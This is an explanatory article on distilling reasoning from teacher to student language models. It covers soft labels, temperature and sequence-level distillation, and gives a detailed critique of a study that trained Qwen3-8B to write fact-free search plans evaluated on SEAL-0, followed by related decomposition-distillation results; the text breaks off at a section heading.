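# Distilling reasoning without facts: what a student model takes from its teacher and what it does not

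## What can a teacher model pass on to a student?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. The "knowledge" in its full name, "knowledge distillation", covers both skill at working through a problem and facts about the world. Language models have a great deal of both, but facts go out of date and take up room in a small model, so some researchers would like to pass on the skill and leave the student to look the facts up. Whether that is possible depends on what the teacher supplies and what the student already had.

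### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which determine the logits for a given text.

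Most of that adjusting happens in pre-training. The model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure changes the weights to lower the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model needs a fact to predict the end of "The Danube flows into the" and a method, or something that works like one, to predict the last line of a worked sum. Pre-training uses the same loss for both, so the model learns facts and skills together. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights, without looking anything up.

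Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on narrower material such as answers to questions. Distillation can happen during pre-training or fine-tuning, but a student meant to learn reasoning has usually been pre-trained first.

### Soft labels and temperature

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published the idea in 2006 as "model compression". *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, by Ba and Caruana, describes the method as passing unlabelled data through a large, accurate model or an ensemble of models, recording the scores, and training a small network to reproduce them. The small networks had a thousandth as many parameters (weights) and were often just as accurate.

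*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and standard form. The paper starts from the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. An image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a BMW still gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratios between such probabilities carry information about how the classifier generalises. A soft label keeps this information because it gives the full distribution over possible answers, whereas a hard label gives only a single answer.

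The trouble is that a good teacher is often so confident that its wrong answers hardly register. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits *z* by a temperature *T* before applying softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a teacher has to complete "The longer of the two rivers is the", and its logits are 10 for "Danube", 5 for "Rhine" and 1 for "Thames". These numbers are invented, and we ignore all other tokens.

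| Temperature | Danube | Rhine | Thames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.012% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 24.0% | 10.8% |
| 100 | 34.9% | 33.2% | 31.9% |

Temperature never changes the order of the answers. At temperature 0.5 the soft label is practically a hard label. At 5 you can clearly see that the Rhine is a much better wrong answer than the Thames, and at 100 the distribution is so flat that the preference has nearly vanished again.

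The student's loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, with both models at the same temperature:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\log p_i^{\text{student}}(T)$$

Take two students that both give "Danube" 65%. One splits the remainder 24 to 11 in favour of the Rhine, the other 24 to 11 in favour of the Thames. Against a hard label they score the same, −ln 0.65, or about 0.43, because only the probability of "Danube" enters the sum. Against the soft label at temperature 5 they score about 0.86 and 0.96, so training pushes the second student towards the teacher's ranking. (Many papers write the loss as a KL divergence instead, a measure of mismatch that comes in a forward and a reverse direction; the forward one differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the student cannot affect.)

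Where the correct answers were available, Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding an ordinary hard-label loss at temperature 1, with a considerably lower weight. They also multiplied the soft loss by *T*². The reason is in the gradient, the quantity that tells the training procedure which way to move each logit. For the student's logit *zᵢ* it is (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*)/*T*, where *q* is the student's distribution and *p* the teacher's. Raising the temperature flattens both distributions, so the difference between them also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. With *N* possible answers, teacher logits *vᵢ*, and both sets of logits centred on zero, the gradient at high temperature comes to about

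$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N\,T^2}$$

Without the correction, raising the temperature would leave the soft labels with little influence on training. The formula also shows that at very high temperature, distillation amounts to matching logits directly, which is what Ba and Caruana did. They had noticed that logits of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, so softmax discards some of the teacher's information before any of it reaches the student.

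On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training material. The student did badly on 3s at first, mainly because its bias term for that digit was too low. After the researchers raised the term to the value that worked best on the test set, the student classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. Its information about 3s came from the teacher's soft labels for thousands of 2s, 8s and other digits, which indicated how much each image resembled a 3.

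### Training on text the teacher has written

An image classifier gives one answer per image. A language model produces a sequence, and that opens a second route. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two for machine translation. In their word-level version the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each word of a reference translation. In the sequence-level version the target is the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. Nobody can add up a sum over all possible sentences, so they replaced the distribution with a single output:

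1. Train a teacher.
2. Have it translate the training set, using beam search, a procedure that keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were the real data.

Kim and Rush found that sequence-level students did better than word-level ones on English to German and about as well on Thai to English. This was despite the fact that the one sentence used to approximate the teacher's distribution held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German to English, and 2.3% for Thai to English.

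Developers use this method today when they fine-tune a small model on a large model's written answers, though they often sample the text instead of using beam search. Each token the teacher wrote serves as a hard label. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models don't need to share a vocabulary, as they must for ordinary matching of probabilities. Text can also contain anything, such as an answer, an argument or a list of things to look up, so the developer can choose what goes into the student's training material, which a soft label over a few answers hardly allows.

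### One question, five kinds of training material

An example is the question "Which is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" *The Danube River Basin Facts and Figures* (Gascoigne), a brochure from the international commission that protects the Danube, gives its length as 2,857 km. *Length of the Rhine (Update 2015)* (CHR, 2015) gives the Rhine's official length as 1,232.7 km, the sum of a Swiss, a German and a Dutch stretch. A teacher could turn the question into any of the following.

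| Signal | What the student trains on | Does it contain the lengths? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | Danube | No |
| Soft label | Danube 99.3%, Rhine 0.67%, Thames 0.012% | No |
| Reasoning trace | The Danube is 2,857 km long. The Rhine is about 1,233 km long. 2,857 is more than 1,233, so the Danube is longer. | Yes, in the teacher's own words |
| Plan | Look up the length of the Danube in km. Look up the length of the Rhine in km. Compare result 1 with result 2. Name the river with the larger figure. | No |
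| Search trajectory | Search for "Danube length km"; a page comes back with 2,857 km. Search for "Rhine length km"; a page comes back with 1,232.7 km. The first figure is larger. Answer: Danube. | Yes, in the pages the search tool returned |

The plan follows the format in *Distilling Reasoning Without Knowledge* (Kietkajornrit, Tarifi and Asgharbeygi, 2026), which defines a plan for a question *q* as *P(q)* = (*R*, *F*). *R* is a sequence of abstract steps, and *F* is a set of fact requests, each naming one piece of information for a tool to fetch or compute. Later requests can refer to the results of earlier ones by number, so the plan can describe a comparison between two figures before either is known.

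A training target can omit the rivers' lengths and still contain facts. The hard label contains the fact that the Danube is the longer river but no method for working that out, so a student that learns to answer "Danube" gains nothing it could use to compare the Mekong and the Niger. The soft label in the table is much the same, but adds some information about which mistakes are plausible. If the teacher supplies its probabilities at every token of the reasoning trace, the student also receives the digits of both lengths, along with any other digits to which the teacher gave substantial probability. Even the plan contains a little factual information, since whoever writes it must have taken the Danube and the Rhine to be rivers.

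This example mixes reasoning structure with factual content, and swapping the rivers separates them. If the trace compares the Mekong and the Niger instead, both lengths change, and perhaps also whether the answer is the first or second river named, but there are still two lengths to find before they can be compared. The reasoning structure is which steps are taken, in what order, and how each depends on the others, whatever the particular facts are. The lengths are factual content, meaning specific claims about the world that cannot be worked out from the question alone.

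DW's *Rhine rethink* (2010) recounts that atlases and official publications gave the Rhine's length as 1,320 km for decades. Bruno Kremer, a biologist in Cologne, found 1,230 km in older books and concluded that someone had swapped two digits around 1960 and that later publishers had copied the mistake. He checked by adding up the distances along the river. Reasoning alone would not have exposed the error. A teacher that had learned the wrong figure would write a trace with a flawless structure, the correct answer and a false length, and a student could learn all three.

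### The multiplication table

Other cases are harder to classify as fact or skill. By the definition above, 7 × 8 = 56 is not factual content, because anyone who can add can work it out from the question. But most people recall it, and a model might too.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, offer evidence that arithmetic is closer to memory than the definition suggests. They estimated how strongly a language model's loss, averaged over a broad sample of text, depends on different directions in its weights. They then deleted the directions that matter little on average, which were disproportionately active when the model recited memorised passages. Afterwards, the model scored 95–106% of its earlier level on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with the relevant text, 74–86% on factual questions without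 any text, and 66–74% on arithmetic.

This does not prove that the model stores a multiplication table. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic and fact retrieval both rely on specialised, narrowly used parts of the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation to individual neurons. They found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorisation. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and together they produce the right answer most of the time. So structure and content may not be separate inside the weights, even though a reader can distinguish them clearly enough in a text by asking what follows from the question.

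### Stated, learned and already known

Claims about what a student gets from its teacher often mix three questions that need different evidence: what the training text states, what the student learns from it, and what the student already knew.

Kietkajornrit and colleagues checked their teacher's plans by hand to confirm that they contained no factual answers or retrieved evidence. This check is sensible and is enough to show what the plans state, but it cannot establish what a model will do after training on them.

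A student can learn less than the text states, as in the familiar case of a model that trains on a trace with both river lengths and retains neither. It can also learn more, as with Hinton and colleagues' missing 3s. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* that soft labels can even pass on arbitrary items that the teacher has memorised and the student was never shown.

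The student that Kietkajornrit and colleagues trained on plans was Qwen3-8B, an openly available, pre-trained model with eight billion parameters. Keeping facts out of the plans did not remove the facts it had already learned. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how many facts a model can learn in pre-training, and which kind. They followed a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text, without a teacher. To test it, they sorted a set of factual questions by how sure a larger teacher model was of the answer's first token. By the end of pre-training, the small model predicted that token correctly for 67% of the questions on which the teacher was surest, and for 5% of those on which the teacher was least sure.

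A closed-book test, with no documents or search, therefore means little if researchers run it only after distillation. A student distilled only on plans might still give the length of the Danube. To find out whether the plans contributed to that answer, researchers need to ask the same model the same question before distillation.

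## How is a student trained on plans with the facts left out?

Kietkajornrit and colleagues made the most direct attempt to pass on reasoning without facts, in the study that supplied the plan format for the Danube and the Rhine. They trained a small model to write plans and leave the facts to a search engine. They did this because an ordinary language model has to work out what information a question calls for, recall it and reason with it, all in one stretch of text. If it can't recall a fact, nothing makes it stop, and it often makes up a plausible one, which is known as a hallucination.

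### Four stages

A plan *P(q)* = (*R*, *F*) consists of abstract steps *R* and fact requests *F*. The system answers a question *q* in four stages:

1. Planning: the student writes the steps and the requests *f*₁ to *f*<sub>M</sub> in JSON, a text format that other software can read.
2. Retrieval: for each request, a search tool fetches raw evidence *E*.
3. Extraction: a language model reduces the evidence to one short fact, *x̂*.
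4. Aggregation: a language model writes the answer *a* from the question, the steps and the facts.

In symbols:

$$E_m = \text{Retrieve}(f_m), \qquad \hat{x}_m = \text{Extract}(f_m, E_m), \qquad a = \text{Aggregate}\big(q, R, \{f_m, \hat{x}_m\}_{m=1}^{M}\big)$$

Every request is labeled "web" or "compute". Web requests go to Google through SerpAPI, a service that returns the results page as structured data. For compute requests, a language model does the arithmetic or comparison using earlier results. The software runs the requests in order, and if one refers to an earlier result by number, it inserts that result before running the request.

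Only the planner is trained. The extractor, the compute step, the aggregator and a repair step for plans with broken JSON all use the original Qwen3-8B with prompts. The student's training can therefore affect an answer only through the plan, which makes it easy to swap planners and keep everything else the same. The extractor works only from Google's results page, and the pipeline does not open the web pages listed there.

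### The teacher's rules

The teacher, GPT-5.2, wrote a plan for every training question under a long list of rules, the first of which was never to answer the question. Each web request had to be something a person might type into a search engine and find answered in the top results. It could ask for only one fact, which ruled out lists and tables. Arithmetic, counting and date calculations went into compute requests, which could use only earlier results. If one search would settle the question, the teacher could not split it up. The teacher had to request today's date instead of assuming it, and if the question rested on a doubtful assumption, the plan had to check that assumption first.

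The paper's example of a question with a doubtful premise is "How long has Elon Musk been X Corp.'s CEO?" GPT-5.2's plan looks up the company's CEO and compares the name with Musk's. It then requests the date Musk took the job and today's date, and the compute step calculates the time between them. Under the reasoning steps, the aggregator should report that duration if the names match and otherwise reply that the question doesn't apply.

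The plan requests the start date whether or not the premise holds, although Kietkajornrit and colleagues describe the request as coming only after the premise has been confirmed. The plan marks this request as independent of earlier results, and the software runs every request, so a search for the date on which Musk became chief executive goes out even if somebody else has the job. The aggregator then has to ignore the result. More generally, the student writes the whole plan before it sees any results, so if the first search returns the wrong person, all the later requests are about the wrong person too.

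### Training on 1,596 plans

The training questions came from three places. GPT-5.1 wrote 900, in nine categories such as economics, medicine and sports. Another 100 came from the hard part of HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents. These were about named people, a subject GPT models tend to avoid when writing questions. The remaining 596 came from a version of FreshQA that ran to November 24, 2025. FreshQA is a benchmark of questions that require up-to-date information. The researchers made sure none of the training questions also appeared in their test.

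The student, Qwen3-8B, learned to reproduce the plans token by token, with the teacher's text as hard labels. The researchers used loss masking, which leaves some tokens, usually the instructions and the question, out of the training objective so that the student reads them but does not train to produce them. They trained on one graphics card with QLoRA, a variant of LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small added correction, and QLoRA also stores the fixed weights at four-bit precision to save memory.

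At 16 plans per update, one pass through the data takes about 100 updates. That is very little compared with pre-training, but it can be enough to teach a format and a habit. The original weights don't change, so Qwen3-8B presumably retains the facts it learned in pre-training.

### How old is the youngest grandmaster?

Kietkajornrit and colleagues asked all their systems one question on January 7, 2026: "What is the current age of the youngest grandmaster of chess?" The expected answer was 16. The student's plan contained four requests.

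| Request | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| youngest grandmaster of chess | web | Abhimanyu Mishra |
| date of birth of result 1 | web | February 5, 2009 |
| today's date | web | January 7, 2026 |
| age in full years on result 3 for someone born on result 2 | compute | 16 |

The aggregator gave the correct answer after 30.8 seconds, including 20.6 seconds spent carrying out the requests. From February 5, the same plan would produce 17, but a student that had memorised "16" would be wrong.

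For comparison, the researchers asked the original Qwen3-8B the question without search. They left on its reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long trace before it answers. The model kept returning to Magnus Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin for 255 seconds, then hit its length limit without answering. At one point it wrote "Abhimanyu Khatri", which is half right, so the student's starting weights already contained a garbled version of the fact.

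They also tried the original model as the planner, with the same prompt as the teacher. In reasoning mode, it combined two lookups into one request, "youngest chess grandmaster's date of birth". The extractor returned May 29, 2006, someone else's birthday, and the final answer was 19. Because the plan didn't include a request for the name, no later step could expose the mistake. This is a good reason for the rule of one fact per request.

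But with reasoning mode off, the untrained planner also got the question right, using almost the same four requests as the student. Its first search, "youngest chess grandmaster ever", was if anything better than the student's. The question is ambiguous: "youngest grandmaster" could mean the person who earned the title at the youngest age or the person who is the youngest grandmaster now. The expected answer is based on the first meaning. The student's reasoning steps mention the "youngest current chess grandmaster", which sounds more like the second, but its vaguer search happened to return the record holder.

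### SEAL-0

To measure how often plans help, Kietkajornrit and colleagues used SEAL-0, the hardest part of a benchmark for models with web search called SealQA. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a search brings up conflicting, noisy or useless results. One question is which award Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio most recently won together for their work on deep neural networks. Most results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

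Researchers wrote the questions by hand, spending an average of more than an hour on each. For SEAL-0, they kept only the 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller versions of both and Llama-4-Scout all failed over 10 to 15 attempts, with and without browsing.

This filter gives models that played no part in it an advantage on SEAL-0, which matters when comparing scores. Kietkajornrit and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o get 0% on SEAL-0 even with search, but both were bound to, because Pham and colleagues threw out any question that either model could answer. On SEAL-HARD, a wider set of 254 questions that includes the ones the filter rejected, GPT-4.1 with search gets 20.5%.

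The table gives the results, with the percentages converted back to numbers of questions. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate how far a percentage from so few questions might be from the system's true rate on similar questions.

| System | Correct out of 111 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search, reasoning on | 2 | 1.8% | 0.5–6.3% | 159.9 |
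| Prompted planner, reasoning on | 4 | 3.6% | 1.4–8.9% | 107.9 |
| Prompted planner, reasoning off | 7 | 6.3% | 3.1–12.4% | 41.1 |
| Trained student planner | 12 | 10.8% | 6.3–18.0% | 27.8 |

### Twelve against seven

The relevant comparison for distillation is between the trained student and the prompted planner with reasoning off, because everything after the plan is the same for both. The student got five more questions right, which could be a real improvement or luck.

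Both systems answered the same questions, so we can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the student got right and *c* the number that only the prompted planner got right. If training made no difference, each of these *b* + *c* questions was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

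We know that *b* − *c* = 5, but the paper doesn't report how many questions both systems got right, and the result depends on that.

| Both correct | Only the student | Only the prompted planner | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 12 | 7 | 0.36 |

Even in the most favourable case, where the student correctly answered every question the prompted planner did, plus five more, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in sixteen, which is above the usual threshold of one in twenty. The results therefore favour the student but don't establish that it is better, let alone that learned planning structures are "essential", as the paper concludes. The claim that reasoning mode harms the prompted planner has even weaker support, with seven correct answers against four and *p* of at least 0.25.

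The evidence that the student beats the original model without search is much stronger, with *p* between 0.002 and 0.013 whatever the overlap. But the search engine, pipeline, reasoning mode and training all differ in that comparison.

Other sources of error add to this. The models always chose the most probable token, which removes randomness from the text, but the researchers report only one trained student, and another training run might have scored a little higher or lower. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, following SealQA's method. Pham and colleagues found that it agreed with human graders on 98 of 100 answers. At that rate it would misjudge about two of the 111, which is a lot when the difference is five.

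The drop in time from 159.9 to 27.8 seconds came mostly from turning reasoning mode off. Training saved 13 seconds, or about a third, compared with the prompted planner with reasoning off. Kietkajornrit and colleagues attribute that saving to shorter, better-defined requests and to plans that no longer needed repair.

### How much could a better plan help?

SEAL-0 is an awkward test for a planner because answering its questions takes more than good planning. Pham and colleagues also tested models on SEAL-HARD with only the documents that supported the right answer, and GPT-4.1 still answered 48.0% correctly and o3-mini 56.7%. In the student's pipeline, an eight-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode off has to work out the answer from the documents. People find the questions hard too. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample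 of 50 from SEAL-HARD, and the best reached 64%.

The teacher's rules don't suit some of the questions. One of the SEAL-0 examples in Kietkajornrit and colleagues' paper asks how many of the 50 most-followed Instagram accounts belong to people or organisations based in the United States. The natural way to answer is to open a table and count, but the rules forbid requests for lists and tables, and the pipeline can't open a page. A planner that follows the rules has to request the accounts one at a time or look for a published total, if one exists.

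The award question is difficult for a different reason. A planner would probably turn it into a single search, which the rules favor, and most of the results would name the Turing Award. The extractor would then have to find a later prize described in a less prominent result.

### Where SEAL-0 scores stand now

Kietkajornrit and colleagues called their result "near state-of-the-art" and cited only one notably higher score, 17.1% for OpenAI's o3. Pham and colleagues, who added newer models after releasing the benchmark, measured 43.2% for GPT-5 with search. The teacher, GPT-5.2, is also far ahead of its student. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of small search agents, lists it at 42.3%, or 47 of 111 questions.

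By November 2026 small models had passed both. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, reported 61.26% (68 questions) for an agent with nine billion parameters, only slightly larger than the student, and 65.77% (73 questions) for one with 27 billion. They trained these agents on different material, complete searches. Qwen3.5-9B, the model they started from, is a more telling comparison for the value of plans. With no extra training in search, it got 28.83% (32 questions) in their test setup, well over twice the trained planner's total.

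Part of the gap comes from the newer model and part from the tools. Chen and colleagues' agents can open web pages, run code and change their approach after each result. The two trained agents also check their own work and may try again. Chen and colleagues warn that changing the tools, prompts or retry rules can alter a score considerably even when the model stays the same, so comparing 61% with 11% does not isolate the effect of the training methods. The comparison does show that a model of this size can score far above 10.8% on SEAL-0.

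A search engine could also find the benchmark itself. SealQA's questions and answers are public on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, and Chen and colleagues blocked that site during their tests. *Glasseek* reports that on BrowseComp, another search benchmark, blocking such pages and access to stray files cut one agent's accuracy from 63.4% to 58.3%. Kietkajornrit and colleagues mention no such precaution. Their system got only 12 answers right, so it probably gained little from finding the benchmark, but even one or two answers would be a meaningful share of that total.

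### Explanations the experiment leaves open

If the five extra answers do reflect an improvement, the cause could be better decomposition or better formatting. The prompted planner in reasoning mode often wrote malformed or ambiguous plans, while the student's plans needed no repair. A student that had learned only to write tidy JSON and short queries might therefore also have answered more questions correctly. The researchers could have tested this by restricting every planner to valid JSON, since software can block any token that would break the format.

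Kietkajornrit and colleagues could also have run GPT-5.2's own plans through the pipeline. If those plans had produced only 13 or 14 correct answers, the student would already plan about as well as the pipeline allows, and the remaining errors would come from search, extraction and aggregation. If they had produced 30, the student would have failed to learn most of its teacher's planning skill. The researchers argue that separate stages make errors easier to trace, but they don't report how many errors came from each stage.

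There is also no plain search baseline, in which Qwen3-8B gets the Google results for the original question. Pham and colleagues tested a similar baseline on other models and found that Self-Ask, a prompting method that splits a question into sub-questions, generally worked better than pasting in results for the whole question. This supports the idea behind the plans. But both methods made DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less accurate than they were without search, so breaking a question down doesn't protect every model from bad search results.

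The test also doesn't show whether the planning skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question. More than a third of the training questions came from FreshQA, whose lead author, Tu Vu, also co-wrote SealQA. The two benchmarks have no questions in common in this study, but both include questions whose answers change over time, and SealQA uses FreshQA's scheme for sorting questions by how fast their answers change.

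Kietkajornrit and colleagues promise "reliable" language models in their abstract, but accuracy is only part of reliability. The prompt tells the aggregator to say when the facts are insufficient, so some of the student's 99 failures may have been such admissions and others confident falsehoods. SealQA's grader has separate grades for "incorrect" and "not attempted", but Kietkajornrit and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so readers can't tell how often their system hallucinates.

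### Where the facts still are

Kietkajornrit and colleagues tested the original Qwen3-8B without search but never tested the student that way, so the study can't show whether training changed what the model knows. SEAL-0 would be a poor test of this anyway. The original model got only two questions right, too few to detect a loss, and a gain of one or two would be indistinguishable from luck. A useful test would need hundreds of ordinary factual questions, including some about the people and companies in the training plans.

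The rest of the pipeline can also draw on facts learned in pre-training, because the extractor, the compute step and the aggregator are all the original Qwen3-8B. Their prompts forbid them to use outside knowledge, but the paper reports no check that they complied. One check would be to change Mishra's year of birth in the search results to 2007. If the aggregator still answered 16, rather than the 18 that the altered results support, it would be relying on something other than those results.

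Memorized facts can help on this benchmark. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly answered 15.3% of SEAL-0 without search. That is 17 questions, five more than the student's whole pipeline answered with Google. An eight-billion-parameter model stores far fewer facts, so the effect here is probably small, but "without knowledge" is a more accurate description of the training plans than of the system that uses them.

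Kietkajornrit and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be no better than its search results, and that a failed search directly affects the answer. They also note that searching and extracting take most of the time, which could be a problem for services that handle many questions at once. They want tests on easier questions whose answers change over time. Such tests would also help establish whether the planners differ. If the true rates were 10.8% and 6.3%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 600 questions per planner if each answered a separate set, and somewhat fewer if both answered the same questions.

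The largest gap in the design, which more questions would not fill, is that all the training material was plans. To find out what leaving out the facts does, the researchers would have needed to train at least two more students from Qwen3-8B on the same 1,596 questions, one with the teacher's answers and one with its full reasoning traces.

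## Does learning to break problems down carry over to new subjects better than learning answers?

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar comparison between training on plans and training on answers in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, using older models. They concluded that decomposition, the skill of breaking a question into sub-questions, is easier to distill than the skill of answering them and carries over better to new subjects. Their figures do favor decomposition on new subjects, but mainly because training on answers hurt performance there so much, while training on decomposition didn't hurt it or help it much.

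### Swapping one half of the teacher

Wu and colleagues give the example of asking who is older, Messi or Ronaldo. A reader can tell from the wording alone that the question requires finding two ages and comparing them, but answering it requires knowing the ages. The researchers therefore predicted that a small model could learn from a modest number of examples to split questions into parts, but that answering them would require more knowledge than it could hold.

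Wu and colleagues divided the work of answering a question between two models. The decomposer writes up to three sub-questions, and the solver answers those in order and then the original question. The teacher was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the main student was Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained one copy of the student on the teacher's sub-questions and another on the teacher's answers to them. They then gave each copy one of the two jobs and left the other job to the teacher.

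The first dataset, GSM8K, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. DROP contains questions about passages of text, such as how many field goals two football teams kicked in the first half. Both datasets include the facts needed to answer their questions. Each of Bamboogle's 125 questions requires combining two facts that it doesn't supply, as in "When was the longest bridge in the world opened?"

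| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Untrained student | Teacher | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Distilled student | Teacher | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Teacher | Untrained student | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Teacher | Distilled student | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, where they measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The distilled decomposer roughly matched the teacher, but the distilled solver scored far lower.

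Compared with the untrained student instead of the teacher, though, the distilled solver gained 21 points on GSM8K and the distilled decomposer gained only 4. The decomposer had little left to learn, because the teacher already scored 62.9 with Vicuna's own sub-questions.

On GSM8K, most of the improvement seems to have come from making the solver take the problem in steps, and the teacher didn't need especially good sub-questions. When it answered the problems directly, it scored only 20.3, probably because it wrote down almost no working. Wu and colleagues put the cost of those short answers at about $0.01 for the whole test, against $0.63 when the teacher worked through its own sub-questions.

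### From arithmetic to reading, and back

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained students on GSM8K and tested them on DROP, and vice versa. For this test they used slightly better students, trained with the help of the datasets' correct answers. The decomposer trained only on sub-questions that had led the teacher to the right answer, and the solver trained on the correct final answer instead of the teacher's. In the table below, each student does one of the two jobs and the teacher does the other.

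| Student's job | Tested on | Untrained | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | DROP | 47.1 | 51.1 | 58.0 |
| Decomposer | GSM8K | 62.9 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
| Solver | DROP | 21.3 | 8.0 | 20.3 |
| Solver | GSM8K | 28.1 | 11.3 | 51.6 |

Wu and colleagues find that the transferred decomposer performs only slightly worse than the teacher. But the untrained student was already close to the teacher, so the share of the training gain that carries over is a better measure of transfer. When trained on arithmetic and tested on reading, the decomposer gained about a third as much as it would have from training on DROP itself. Training on reading added almost nothing on arithmetic (0.2 points, or about three problems out of 1,319).

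The solvers did worse than if they had never been trained. This is weaker evidence that solving is the less portable skill than it seems, because training on decomposition also made the model much worse at other work. When Wu and colleagues used their distilled decomposer as a solver, it scored 6.0 on GSM8K, against 28.4 for the untrained student on the same sub-questions. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of output can make a model produce that kind of output whatever the task. When the subject changes, a decomposer still writes sub-questions, which the teacher can interpret, but a solver has to give the final answer in the form the new test expects, with no other model to correct it.

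### Was the solver short of facts?

Wu and colleagues attribute the solver's poor results mainly to the extensive world knowledge that solving requires, which is hard to compress into a much smaller model with a few demonstrations. They argue that decomposition is more abstract, so the student can learn it quickly, much as it is easier to learn a theorem of physics in class than to discover it.

That can't be the main reason on GSM8K or DROP, where the question or passage contains the facts. On DROP, a follow-up test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the training format was the cause. When they trained the solver to give only the final answer, without first answering the sub-questions, its score rose from 13.4 to 53.2, close to the teacher's 55.7. When trained on correct answers, it scored 72.6, well above the teacher, and it did about as well (72.3) with no sub-questions. The student was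 evidently large enough and had enough knowledge. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer format had led it to give the answer to a sub-question as its final answer.

On GSM8K the same change cut the score from 49.0 to 5.5. Arithmetic problems need written working, at least for a model like this. One of the failures in the paper concerns a robe that takes two bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. The solver had all the facts it needed and correctly found two bolts of blue and one of white. The third sub-question then asked for the white fiber again in different words, and the solver went wrong, giving a final answer of 12 instead of 3.

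Only Bamboogle really tests the explanation, and its results fit. After training on the teacher's answers, the solver got 39 of 125 questions right, down from 41. Size alone doesn't determine the score, since Mistral-7B, with about half as many parameters as Vicuna, got 50 right without any such training. The distilled decomposers raised scores on this dataset by a few questions at most, and Mistral trained on the teacher's unfiltered sub-questions did slightly worse as a decomposer than untrained Mistral.

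### Smaller students

Wu and colleagues' students, unlike much smaller models, were large enough to write sensible sub-questions before training began. Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, had earlier trained pairs of GPT-2 models, one to ask sub-questions and one to answer them, on material written largely by GPT-3. Their largest pair, with 774 million parameters per model, solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 14.1% for a single model trained on human-written solutions without sub-questions and 4.6% for one trained on final answers alone.

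When the answering model received GPT-3's sub-questions during the test, the score rose only to 21.1%, so answering was the bigger problem. But the student that asked the questions had not mastered breaking problems down either, and it wrote the same number of sub-questions as GPT-3 for only 42% of problems.

*Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (Tarasov and Shridhar, 2024) tested decomposition separately by having ChatGPT answer the students' sub-questions. ChatGPT solved 57.6% of GSM8K using sub-questions from the best student, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, and 68.2% using its own. Reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of ChatGPT's sub-questions, with rewards for those that had led to the right answer or that ChatGPT had judged useful, did not close the gap. Decomposition is therefore easy to distill only into a student that is already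 fairly capable, and such a student needs it less.

### A plan has to suit the solver

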